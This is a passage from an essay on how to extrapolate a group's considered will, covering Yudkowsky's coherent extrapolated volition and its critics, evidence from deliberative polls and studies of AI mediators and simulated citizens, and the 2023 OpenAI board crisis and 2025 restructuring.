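Yudkowsky had answered a similar suggestion in 2004. If the programmers tell the AI to look for wise people, they have to define wisdom, and he calls this taking over the world by proxy. If the best people alive are not good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate them too, and then it could extrapolate everyone. He asks what we would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. We could not persuade them to extrapolate only us, so we would tell them to include everybody, and he thinks we should take the same advice.

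The post agrees that the terrorists should include everybody, but argues that there is no reason to follow the same rule, because its author is confident that laureates are a better choice than humanity as a whole. That position is at least consistent for a single project acting in secret, but it is useless as a basis for agreement between nations, since each could say the same about its own people.

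Another participant in the forum debate argued for excluding people on the grounds that you lose nothing by it if the result hardly depends on who is included, and if it does depend on that, you gain by leaving out those whose values differ from yours. The first case supports inclusion equally well, because a country that expected the same result either way could include its rivals with little loss and give them less reason to fight.

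Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives the builders a limited role, in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI first works out everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, only to see whether they would approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's volition that would ignore other people's welfare and wishes if it had unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. A firm that built such a system could therefore block a result it found horrible but could not replace it with one of its own choosing.

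### Copies and spoilers

Giving every person equal weight gives people a reason to copy themselves. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, imagines a Dr Evil who learns that the AI will extrapolate humanity's volition next week. He uploads his mind, makes a trillion copies and gives each one a slightly different experience so that it counts as a separate person. The other seven billion people would then have less than 1% of the total weight.

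Yudkowsky partly answers this in his essay: he would start with the people who exist today and let them decide who else counts. But this works only if the AI counts people before Dr Evil's copies exist. The designers could choose an earlier date, but then they would need to explain why Dr Evil's increase in numbers is less legitimate than the growth of some populations over the previous century. A national version would be easier to manipulate because it would take no new technology. A government that expected an extrapolation could naturalise its supporters and expel its critics, and a firm could do the same by hiring and firing.

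Thomas Cederborg found a different weakness. Yudkowsky had suggested settling disagreements with Bostrom's parliament, in which members can concentrate their influence on the issues they care about most. In Bostrom's original version, if the members fail to reach a deal, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose there are 100 members. Ninety-nine would create a future worth 1 to everybody, and one would create a hell worth −100 to everybody else. Without a deal, each ordinary member can expect

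0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A deal that gives them nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better. So the one member who wants a hell can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating one. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery, and said that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway.

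Cederborg's wider objection is that helping a group differs from helping the individuals in it. Some people strongly want to hurt others, and an AI that serves the group may give weight to that wish. He would give each person meaningful influence, from the start, over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern that person. Removing the lottery does not provide this. Yudkowsky's rule that objections should count for more than demands gives some protection, but a large enough majority could still prevail. Yudkowsky comes closest to a reply with the one-way hatch, since a guaranteed personal veto would be a rule the programmers had fixed in advance. Still, the objection seems right about national versions in particular, because the people a nation's citizens most want to hurt may be foreigners, who would have no seat in its parliament.

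### The proposal in 2026

According to the LessWrong wiki's description of Yudkowsky's term, last edited in April 2026, people often use it more loosely for what an idealised version of one person would want, apart from any plan to build an AI. This use is close to the ideal-adviser theories, and the words about growing up together matter little in it. Someone who speaks of a country's CEV might therefore mean the combined volitions of its citizens, or might be treating the country as one large person. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on governing superintelligent AI, lists Yudkowsky's proposal among earlier attempts that have limitations.

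Yudkowsky's restatement on Arbital, last updated in August 2023, presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can align it. He thinks the first advanced AI should do some limited task instead, and everyone could agree in advance to try CEV with the second. He compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, or one halfway between, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. He notes that such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced its answer.

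## Deliberative polls: what a sample of citizens thinks after reflection

Nobody can yet carry out Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but a cruder method has existed since the 1980s, when the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. Organisers bring together a few hundred ordinary people, give them good information and a few days to argue about it, and then ask what they think.

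A deliberative poll starts with a survey of a random sample, like any opinion poll. The participants then receive briefing papers that people with opposing views have checked for balance. They discuss the issues in small groups with a trained moderator, and each group agrees on questions for panels of competing experts. Finally, the participants confidentially answer the original questionnaire again. According to Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, supporters hope this moves people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This is close to Brandt's idea of a fully informed person, although a weekend provides only a small part of that information and reflection.

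Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to reach a consensus or make a group decision. The organisers try to improve each person's judgment and then count the answers, so the poll is a small, real example of extrapolating members' volitions before combining them.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters came to a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them from a nationally representative panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions but did not attend. The participants met in groups of about 13 and used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

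Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrate on 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties beforehand. These are some of the largest shifts in support:

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
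| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Create a government bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's opinions hardly changed, so the weekend probably caused these shifts. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. But Republicans became slightly more opposed to a Green New Deal, and on the 21 proposals that had been less divisive, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

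Some of the changes look like the corrections that philosophers recommend, because participants heard facts and arguments that they could easily have missed at home. Democrats worried about the cost of new programmes when the national debt was already large, and they heard that a single minimum wage might not suit every region. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences became part of the discussion.

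Fishkin and his co-authors report, however, that people in earlier polls who were given only the briefing materials changed their opinions little or not at all. Perhaps people weigh information properly only when they have to discuss it. They may also soften towards opponents they have come to like. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats in Dallas rated Republicans 13 points more warmly after the weekend, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points more warmly. Whether a change of mind that comes from liking someone is a correction or a distortion depends on what the idealisation is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky, who wants to include social influences that make people kinder, might welcome such a change, but someone who wanted to correct only factual mistakes would try to remove it.

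### Ten months later

Most of the shifts in policy opinions did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, participants' scores had moved a long way back towards their starting point, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

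In October 2020, however, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more inclined to think their own opinions worth hearing. The researchers also found that dropouts from the later surveys had not upset the balance between the two groups. It is still surprising that a weekend had so large an effect on votes a year later, when its effect on policy opinions had largely disappeared.

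Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does not undermine the poll as a form of consultation. The poll records what people think when the issues are fresh and they have considered both sides. Afterwards they forget what they learned and return to their usual news and friends. This is a good reply for people who forgot. If Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, forgets, and asks for box A again, his volition is still for box B. But some participants may have thought about the weekend's arguments for longer at home and decided that they were weak, and the surveys do not separate these people from the forgetful ones. Sobel's worry that a person's fully informed selves might disagree at different times therefore applies in practice, since the organisers use the views participants hold on Sunday afternoon because that is when they hand out the questionnaire.

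### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Even if everyone's considered opinion were stable, majority preferences could still form a cycle, as they did when the three Athenians ranked the fleet, the walls and the payout. Discussion could prevent such cycles without making people agree.

Suppose the Athenians come to see their choice as how much to spend on defence. The fleet is the most expensive option, the walls are cheaper, and a payout leaves nothing for defence. The shipwright and the potter can keep their rankings. The rower still wants the payout most but now prefers the walls to the fleet, because the walls leave more money over. The potter and the rower then vote for the walls over the fleet, and the shipwright and the potter vote for the walls over the payout. The cycle is gone, although each of the three still has a different favourite.

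The citizens' preferences have become single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Single-peaked preferences also allow a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly, which would remove Moen's worry about strategic voting in such cases.

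*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether real deliberation has this effect. For each question, it calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. The Athenians' original share would be two-thirds, the lowest possible for three options when nobody is indifferent. Across thirteen questions from nine deliberative polls, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points.

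The increase depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the question. It averaged 14 points for seven questions that had received little public attention, mostly about electricity supply in Texas, but there was no average increase for three high-profile questions (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the future of New Haven's airport). The increase was also larger among the participants who knew most at the end, about 15 points compared with 5 for the rest.

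Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen questions and fell slightly on average. But on eight questions, the option that could beat all the others changed. So a deliberating sample can reach a definite majority choice that differs from the one its members would have made before. This is the kind of result that an extrapolation of a people would have to produce, and it is evidence against the idea that reflection must leave a people with no definite wants.

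The polls are weaker evidence about the questions that matter most to a state. A proposal to merge its AI system with a rival's would presumably be high-profile, and polls on high-profile questions showed little improvement. Among the less informed participants in those polls, the share whose rankings fitted a single line fell by about 11 points. The line may also come from the briefing papers, since papers that compare power stations by cost and pollution encourage readers to rank them on that basis. List and colleagues take the larger effect among knowledgeable participants as a sign that people were learning and not just copying politicians they trusted. That seems right, but those who learned the most from the briefing papers might also have been the most likely to adopt their framing.

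### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Who people deliberate with can reverse the effect of deliberation. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative.

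The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this group polarisation. He gives two explanations, which Fishkin and his co-authors discuss in their study of the Dallas poll. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear support that side. People also compare themselves with others in the group and adjust their views to fit in.

The Dallas poll differed from the Colorado experiment in several ways that could explain the contrast. Its organisers assigned people to groups at random, so Democrats met Republicans. The briefing papers gave both sides of each proposal, moderators tried to cover all the arguments, and the experts disagreed with one another. Nobody had to vote in front of the group. Each of these features should weaken one or both of Sunstein's mechanisms.

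Confidentiality probably isn't the main explanation, because *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements in Colorado became more extreme and more alike. The remaining explanations are the mixture of people and the balance of the arguments. Sunstein (2000) credited the materials and the setting for the lack of systematic polarisation in Fishkin's groups. The polls in which information alone changed few minds suggest that the mixture matters too. An experiment that gave like-minded groups the full set of balanced materials, moderators and experts would help to separate the two.

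The contrast means that anyone extrapolating a people's volition may find no single answer to what a liberal from Boulder would think after reflection. The answer depends on whether the liberal reflects among neighbours or among strangers from Texas. The mixed group is arguably better, because people who have heard both sides know more. Most people would probably accept that reason, but the organisers have to judge which group is better before anyone deliberates.

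The same judgment becomes harder when a whole country deliberates. Americans disagree about the minimum wage, so a random sample of them will include both sides. In a dispute with another country, the sample could be more like the groups in Boulder, with nobody present who would suffer the other side's losses, even if briefing papers described them.

### AI mediators

Deliberative polls are expensive, and Fishkin has argued that it is hard to combine an equal say for everyone, large numbers of participants and careful thought. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a study of an AI system that might help, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to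 lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and ranks a new set.

In the 2024 study, participants endorsed these statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. Unlike a deliberative poll, the system produces a single group opinion, in words that no member wrote. This makes the result look more like an attitude of the group itself. But the designers choose the rule for combining the rankings, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a different rule could give a minority more influence. Drafting can also change people's influence in ways that nobody chose. The first statements reflected majority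 and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority too much weight.

Later experiments with AI facilitators, which take part in a group's discussion, gave mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator selected the correct candidate from several, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred it, even though it measurably steered their discussions. A facilitator may therefore be most useful when there is a right answer and members hold different pieces of the evidence. When members are weighing one good cause against another, their satisfaction with the process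 is poor evidence that the result reflects their own views.

An AI can also replace the other citizens in the discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models for ten minutes. Most discussed proposals from four earlier weekend-long deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy discussions tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the original polls had, and the travel chats did not.

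In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but in the AI conversations it stayed about the same. This may be because a chatbot can supply missing information but cannot replace meeting an opponent. The AI conversations were also much shorter, so Hewitt and colleagues' results do not show which difference mattered.

### Simulated citizens

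Even with faster mediators, the main burden of deliberation is the time it takes from participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people in AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A more radical step would be to replace the participants with language models that simulate an entire population. In the survey version of this, called silicon sampling, researchers give a model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for many descriptions. If simulating a population worked, a government could find out what its people would think after reflection without asking any of them.

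Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 640 simulated South Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. For a typical demographic group, the simulated share choosing a given answer differed from the real share by 29 percentage points. On one question about work and family, every simulated citizen chose a position that only 61% of real respondents had chosen. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group to be more favourable than another, the simulation got the direction right in only 49.

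The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six. They responded to one another, gave reasons and often changed sides, but most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other participants said. When Jang and colleagues repeated the debates with each participant able to see only its own remarks, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion for five of the six models tested.

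Jang and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real deliberation, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The simulated participants, built from 498 people's actual survey records, reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. The models, which included GPT-6-sol, ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so other settings might do better. Still, if a system can't reproduce the known result of a few weeks of reflection, we have little reason to trust its account of what fifty years of reflection would produce.

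To predict what a group will decide, a simulation has to get right both the average answers and which opinions go together in the same person. In the three-member council, two-thirds of the members accepted each condition for the merger, but only A accepted both and so favoured the merger. A simulated council in which two members accept both conditions and the third accepts neither would give the same averages, but a majority would favour the merger.

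Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured this kind of error in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They used complete sets of answers to 100 questions to calculate how far real Americans were from the most similar simulated person. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores mean a worse match.

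| Method | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In these main tests, every language model did worse than a method that ignores connections between a person's answers. That method has the advantage of using the real answer frequencies. In other tests, some larger models and models with more reasoning came close to it or beat it, but none of them matched the statistical model that links pairs of answers.

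Asking a model to simulate one respondent at a time may be part of the trouble. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reviews evidence that models describe a spread of opinion better than they reproduce it through repeated answers. A government might therefore learn more by asking a model what share of the public holds a view than by polling a thousand simulated citizens. But the shares would not show which views the same people tend to hold, so the problem with the council would remain.

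### From the sample to the nation

If the 523 participants were a simple random sample, percentages for the whole group would rarely be off by more than about four points through chance alone. For the roughly 120 Republicans, the margin is about nine points, still much smaller than the 39-point fall in their support for making undocumented immigrants go home first. The Dallas results are therefore reasonable evidence of what American voters would think if they all spent a weekend like that one.

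American voters as a whole did not spend such a weekend, and it would have gone differently if they had. Parties and advertisers would have tried to influence a deliberation that decided something, and there are not enough experts for every group in the country to question. The result shows how members of the public change under one carefully chosen procedure, rather than a view that the United States already holds. The sample is not a group agent either, since the participants were strangers who made no joint decisions and disbanded after the weekend.

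The sample also excluded undocumented immigrants, because the organisers recruited registered voters, even though participants discussed whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the will of humanity as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures. For an institution that affects only some people, they think the relevant part of this set is probably the wills of those people. By that standard, the Dallas sample was the wrong one for immigration policy, however well it represented the electorate. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to combine individual wills into a decision, so a deliberative poll can supply the considered preferences that make up a collective will, in their sense, without settling what the collective should do.

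Governments and voters have treated the results of deliberative polls differently. In South Korea, the government had paused work on the two reactors and promised to respect the panel's conclusion. About 60% of the panel favoured finishing them, and construction resumed. The panel's view mattered because the government, which had the authority to decide, had agreed in advance to defer to it. This is close to the procedural view, since the deliberation was one step in the state's own decision process.

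Australia held a national deliberative poll shortly before its 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. By the end, most participants supported the proposal on the ballot, for a president appointed by parliament. About two weeks later, roughly 55% of voters rejected it. If the poll was a fair guide to what Australians would have wanted after more reflection, the country's decision went against its people's volition. The result still stood, and the participants had no good ground for complaint, because the law had put the question to every voter and the voters had not authorised a sample to answer for them.

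## OpenAI: a company's mission, board, staff and investors

Australian law settled whose answer on the republic counted. A company's answer is harder to identify, because its written purpose, directors, investors and employees can each support a different decision. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, these came into open conflict in November 2023. Much of the record has since become public through a law firm's review, agreements with the attorneys general of two states, and a trial.

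### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

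In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, and the non-profit's board kept control of it. According to Fortune (2023), investors and employees had to accept that the charter "always comes first".

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. Of the four who remained on the board, only the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, and the other three held no shares in it. One of those three, Helen Toner, later testified that no single event had caused the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the same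 court that he was honest.

The staff revolted over the weekend. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by Monday evening, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. Microsoft, a major investor, had promised jobs for all of them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court demanding Altman's return but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, 2026). On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

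### What makes a decision the company's

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This structure consists of a chart of positions, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, including its procedures and established policies. When people in the right positions follow the procedures and carry out the policies, their separate acts become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. A director may vote for a takeover out of spite, but the company's reason is the one that fits its policy.

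On this account, OpenAI dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for a later board, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. OpenAI also rehired him, through another board decision. But the staff letter was not an act of OpenAI, even though 97% of the employees signed it, because no rule gave them the power to choose the directors.

French's two parts suggest two ways of extrapolating a company's volition. We can hold its policies fixed and ask which decision they would support given better information, which is one form of the group view, or hold the chart fixed and ask what the people on it would decide, which is the procedural view. In November 2023, OpenAI's policy was its charter and its chart put a handful of directors in charge, and the two methods might have led to different decisions.

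Some economists would reject both methods. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. They compare it to the wheat market, which people seldom mistake for a person with intentions. On this view, there is no further fact about what OpenAI wanted once we have said that its employees threatened to end their contracts, Microsoft offered them new ones, and the directors gave way.

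Nearly all the staff could easily have moved to Microsoft, which supports the view that a firm is a set of contracts. But contracts do not cover every situation, so people who hold this view still need a way to fill the gaps. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel proposed in 1991 that corporate law should supply the terms the parties would have agreed to if negotiating had taken little time or money. This is an extrapolation from the members alone. OpenAI's investors and employees had agreed to put its charter first, so we can't tell what they would have accepted without working out what the charter requires. OpenAI may have no attitudes of its own, as the contract view holds, but we would still need to interpret its purpose.

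### The purpose in the founding documents

A purpose can't learn, so for this candidate "if it knew more" has to mean that somebody applies the same purpose with better information, as with the ministry's vaccine order.

According to the staff letter, as reported in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories took this as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI. But the directors' statement could have been true, since the mission concerns AGI and humanity, and the company is only a means. Whether OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission depended on facts such as how carefully the same researchers would have worked at Microsoft, and those facts might well have counted against the board.

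However, more facts would not settle what counts as a benefit to humanity. The three-member council had the same difficulty because its charter did not define what serving the people meant. The mission is also not distinctive. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to benefit humanity. Idealising each company's purpose might therefore give nearly the same result for all three. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is ahead fits this, because its purpose would then favour the rival's success over its own.

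Courts already extend charitable purposes to circumstances that the donors did not foresee. Under a doctrine called cy-près (Law French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charity's assets when its original purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal. Traditionally, the court must also find that the donor had a general charitable intention and not just one particular plan in mind. It then picks a new purpose as close as possible to the original.

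Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 for books, newspapers and lectures that would turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, before his trustees could spend the money. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts kept the money from his heirs and directed that it be used to help formerly enslaved people. The court treated the lectures as Jackson's best guess at how to get something else he wanted, much as Yudkowsky treats Fred's request for box A.

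The result depended on how broadly the judges described Jackson's aim. If it was only to end slavery, it had succeeded, and his heirs had a good case. Even trustees who had known him disagreed about how to spend the money. Wendell Phillips wanted to campaign for Black Americans' right to vote, and William Lloyd Garrison preferred to aid the people who had been freed.

Courts can be strict about when the doctrine applies. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left shares worth about $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. When their value rose to hundreds of millions, the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986, a California judge refused because Marin could still use the money and the prospect of doing more good elsewhere was not a sufficient reason to redirect it.

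So cy-près corrects donors' beliefs about the world but not their values, and it begins only after a plan has failed. Within those limits, it is a working example of idealising a purpose without asking what any living member wants, and trustees have to obey the result. It would rarely apply to OpenAI, whose mission is so broad that its failure is hard to imagine. A judge might have to step in if AGI proved impossible to build, but not because somebody had found a more effective way to help humanity.

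### The board

Companies with similar purposes can give decision-making power to different people. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At OpenAI in 2023, the non-profit's board had final authority. On the procedural view, OpenAI's volition was whatever that board would have decided with better information and more time.

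According to OpenAI's 2024 summary of WilmerHale's findings, the directors who dismissed Altman acted quickly and without a full inquiry, gave him no chance to respond, and did not expect to destabilise the company. If they had foreseen the revolt, they might have kept him, or they might have dismissed him a month later, after collecting more evidence and preparing the staff and investors. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, which leaves both possibilities open.

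Giving the board more information would also have been hard. A board depends on its chief executive for much of what it knows. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. More reports from Altman would not have brought them closer to ideal conditions, and giving them a better source would have meant settling part of the dispute in advance.

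After the review, a different board concluded unanimously that Altman was the right leader. Adam D'Angelo was the only director left from the board that had dismissed him. The new board could draw on an investigation of more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, so its conclusion may be what the old board would have decided if it had known more. But the decision may also have changed because the directors did, just as the three-member council's answer could change when D replaced A, without anyone learning anything.

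The procedural view also has difficulty with changes of membership made under pressure. A retired from the council, whereas OpenAI's directors left while nearly the whole staff was threatening to quit. If any change of membership that follows the formal rules is acceptable, then anyone who can put enough pressure on the directors can change the company's volition. A defender of the view could exclude changes made under threat, but would then have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary warning that employees will leave a badly run company.

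### The staff

The letter that nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed in November 2023 is strong evidence that most of them preferred Altman's return to the end of the company, but much weaker evidence that they preferred him to another chief executive. An engineer might have most wanted OpenAI to survive without Altman, but still preferred its survival with him to its collapse. If she believed that it would collapse unless he returned, she had good reason to sign.

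At least two signatories seem to have reasoned this way. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Like the board, she was arguing from the mission, but she reached the opposite conclusion.

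For the staff, knowing more would have meant seeing the board's evidence about Altman, which most of them had not seen, and learning what their colleagues really thought. They could not be sure of their colleagues' views, and each new signature on the public letter made it riskier to stay behind. A secret ballot, held after both sides had presented their evidence and with some assurance that the company would survive, might have produced a smaller majority or none. Such a ballot would have resembled a deliberative poll and been better evidence of employees' considered views than a public letter written over a weekend.

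The answer also depends on who is still on the staff. Campbell left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. She told the jury that the company had become more focused on products and that the mission would be difficult to achieve without work like her team's. If only current employees count, a company can change its staff's considered views by closing a team, even unintentionally. If former employees also count, it is hard to explain why people who have never worked there should not.

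### The investors

Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He thought only people have responsibilities, so his theory is a members-only view in which the members are the shareholders. On a simple reading, extrapolating the company's volition means working out which decision would make the shares most valuable. In November 2023, the decision was almost certainly to bring Altman back, because an AI company without its researchers would have been worth very little.

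But Friedman made an exception that covers OpenAI. When people set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, its managers should aim to provide the service rather than make a profit. OpenAI's investors had accepted the charter's priority, so Friedman's argument gives them no obvious grounds to complain if the board acted on it.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenge the simple reading even for ordinary companies. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they point out that shareholders care about more than money. Friedman would answer that a company can make the profit and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if the good cause is separate from the business. A shareholder of a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines can donate her dividends to gun control, but she might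 achieve more if the shop stopped selling the magazines. Hart and Zingales would therefore have shareholders vote on such policies.

Suppose that releasing an AI model early would add $1 billion to a company's value and do $5 billion of damage to other people. An investor with 1% of the shares would gain $10 million. If she cares about a dollar of other people's losses 1% as much as a dollar of her own, the damage matters to her as much as losing $50 million, so she votes to delay the release. But if a buyer who plans to release the model offers her a good price for her shares, she may accept, because her sale alone is unlikely to determine whether the model is released. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. The same investors can appear to care about the public when they vote but not when they sell, and an extrapolation has to start from either their votes or their sales.

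At least one OpenAI shareholder fits their theory. Todor Markov was one of twelve former employees who offered a brief in 2025 supporting a lawsuit against the company. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. We can't assume that larger investors feel the same way. Many are organisations, and to find out what Microsoft would want on reflection, we would have to choose among its own purpose, board, staff and shareholders.

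### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The first version of the plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would violate OpenAI's charitable purpose, because control over how AGI is developed was essential to the mission and the non-profit could not make up for losing it.

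The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object, and OpenAI changed the plan. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the non-profit and needs the non-profit's written approval to change it.
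- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

These terms rank some of the sources of the company's volition. On safety questions, the mission comes first, the directors interpret it, and the investors' wishes do not count. On other questions, the directors can still weigh profit against the mission. On French's account, the attorneys general changed some of the rules for recognising a decision as OpenAI's own.

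The terms also bind particular people to the mission, without anyone having to decide whether OpenAI has a mind. The non-profit's directors owe duties to the mission and to its beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and her office took OpenAI's to be "all of humanity". She only had to check that OpenAI kept to a purpose it had already adopted, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would have to find out what eight billion people would want on reflection.

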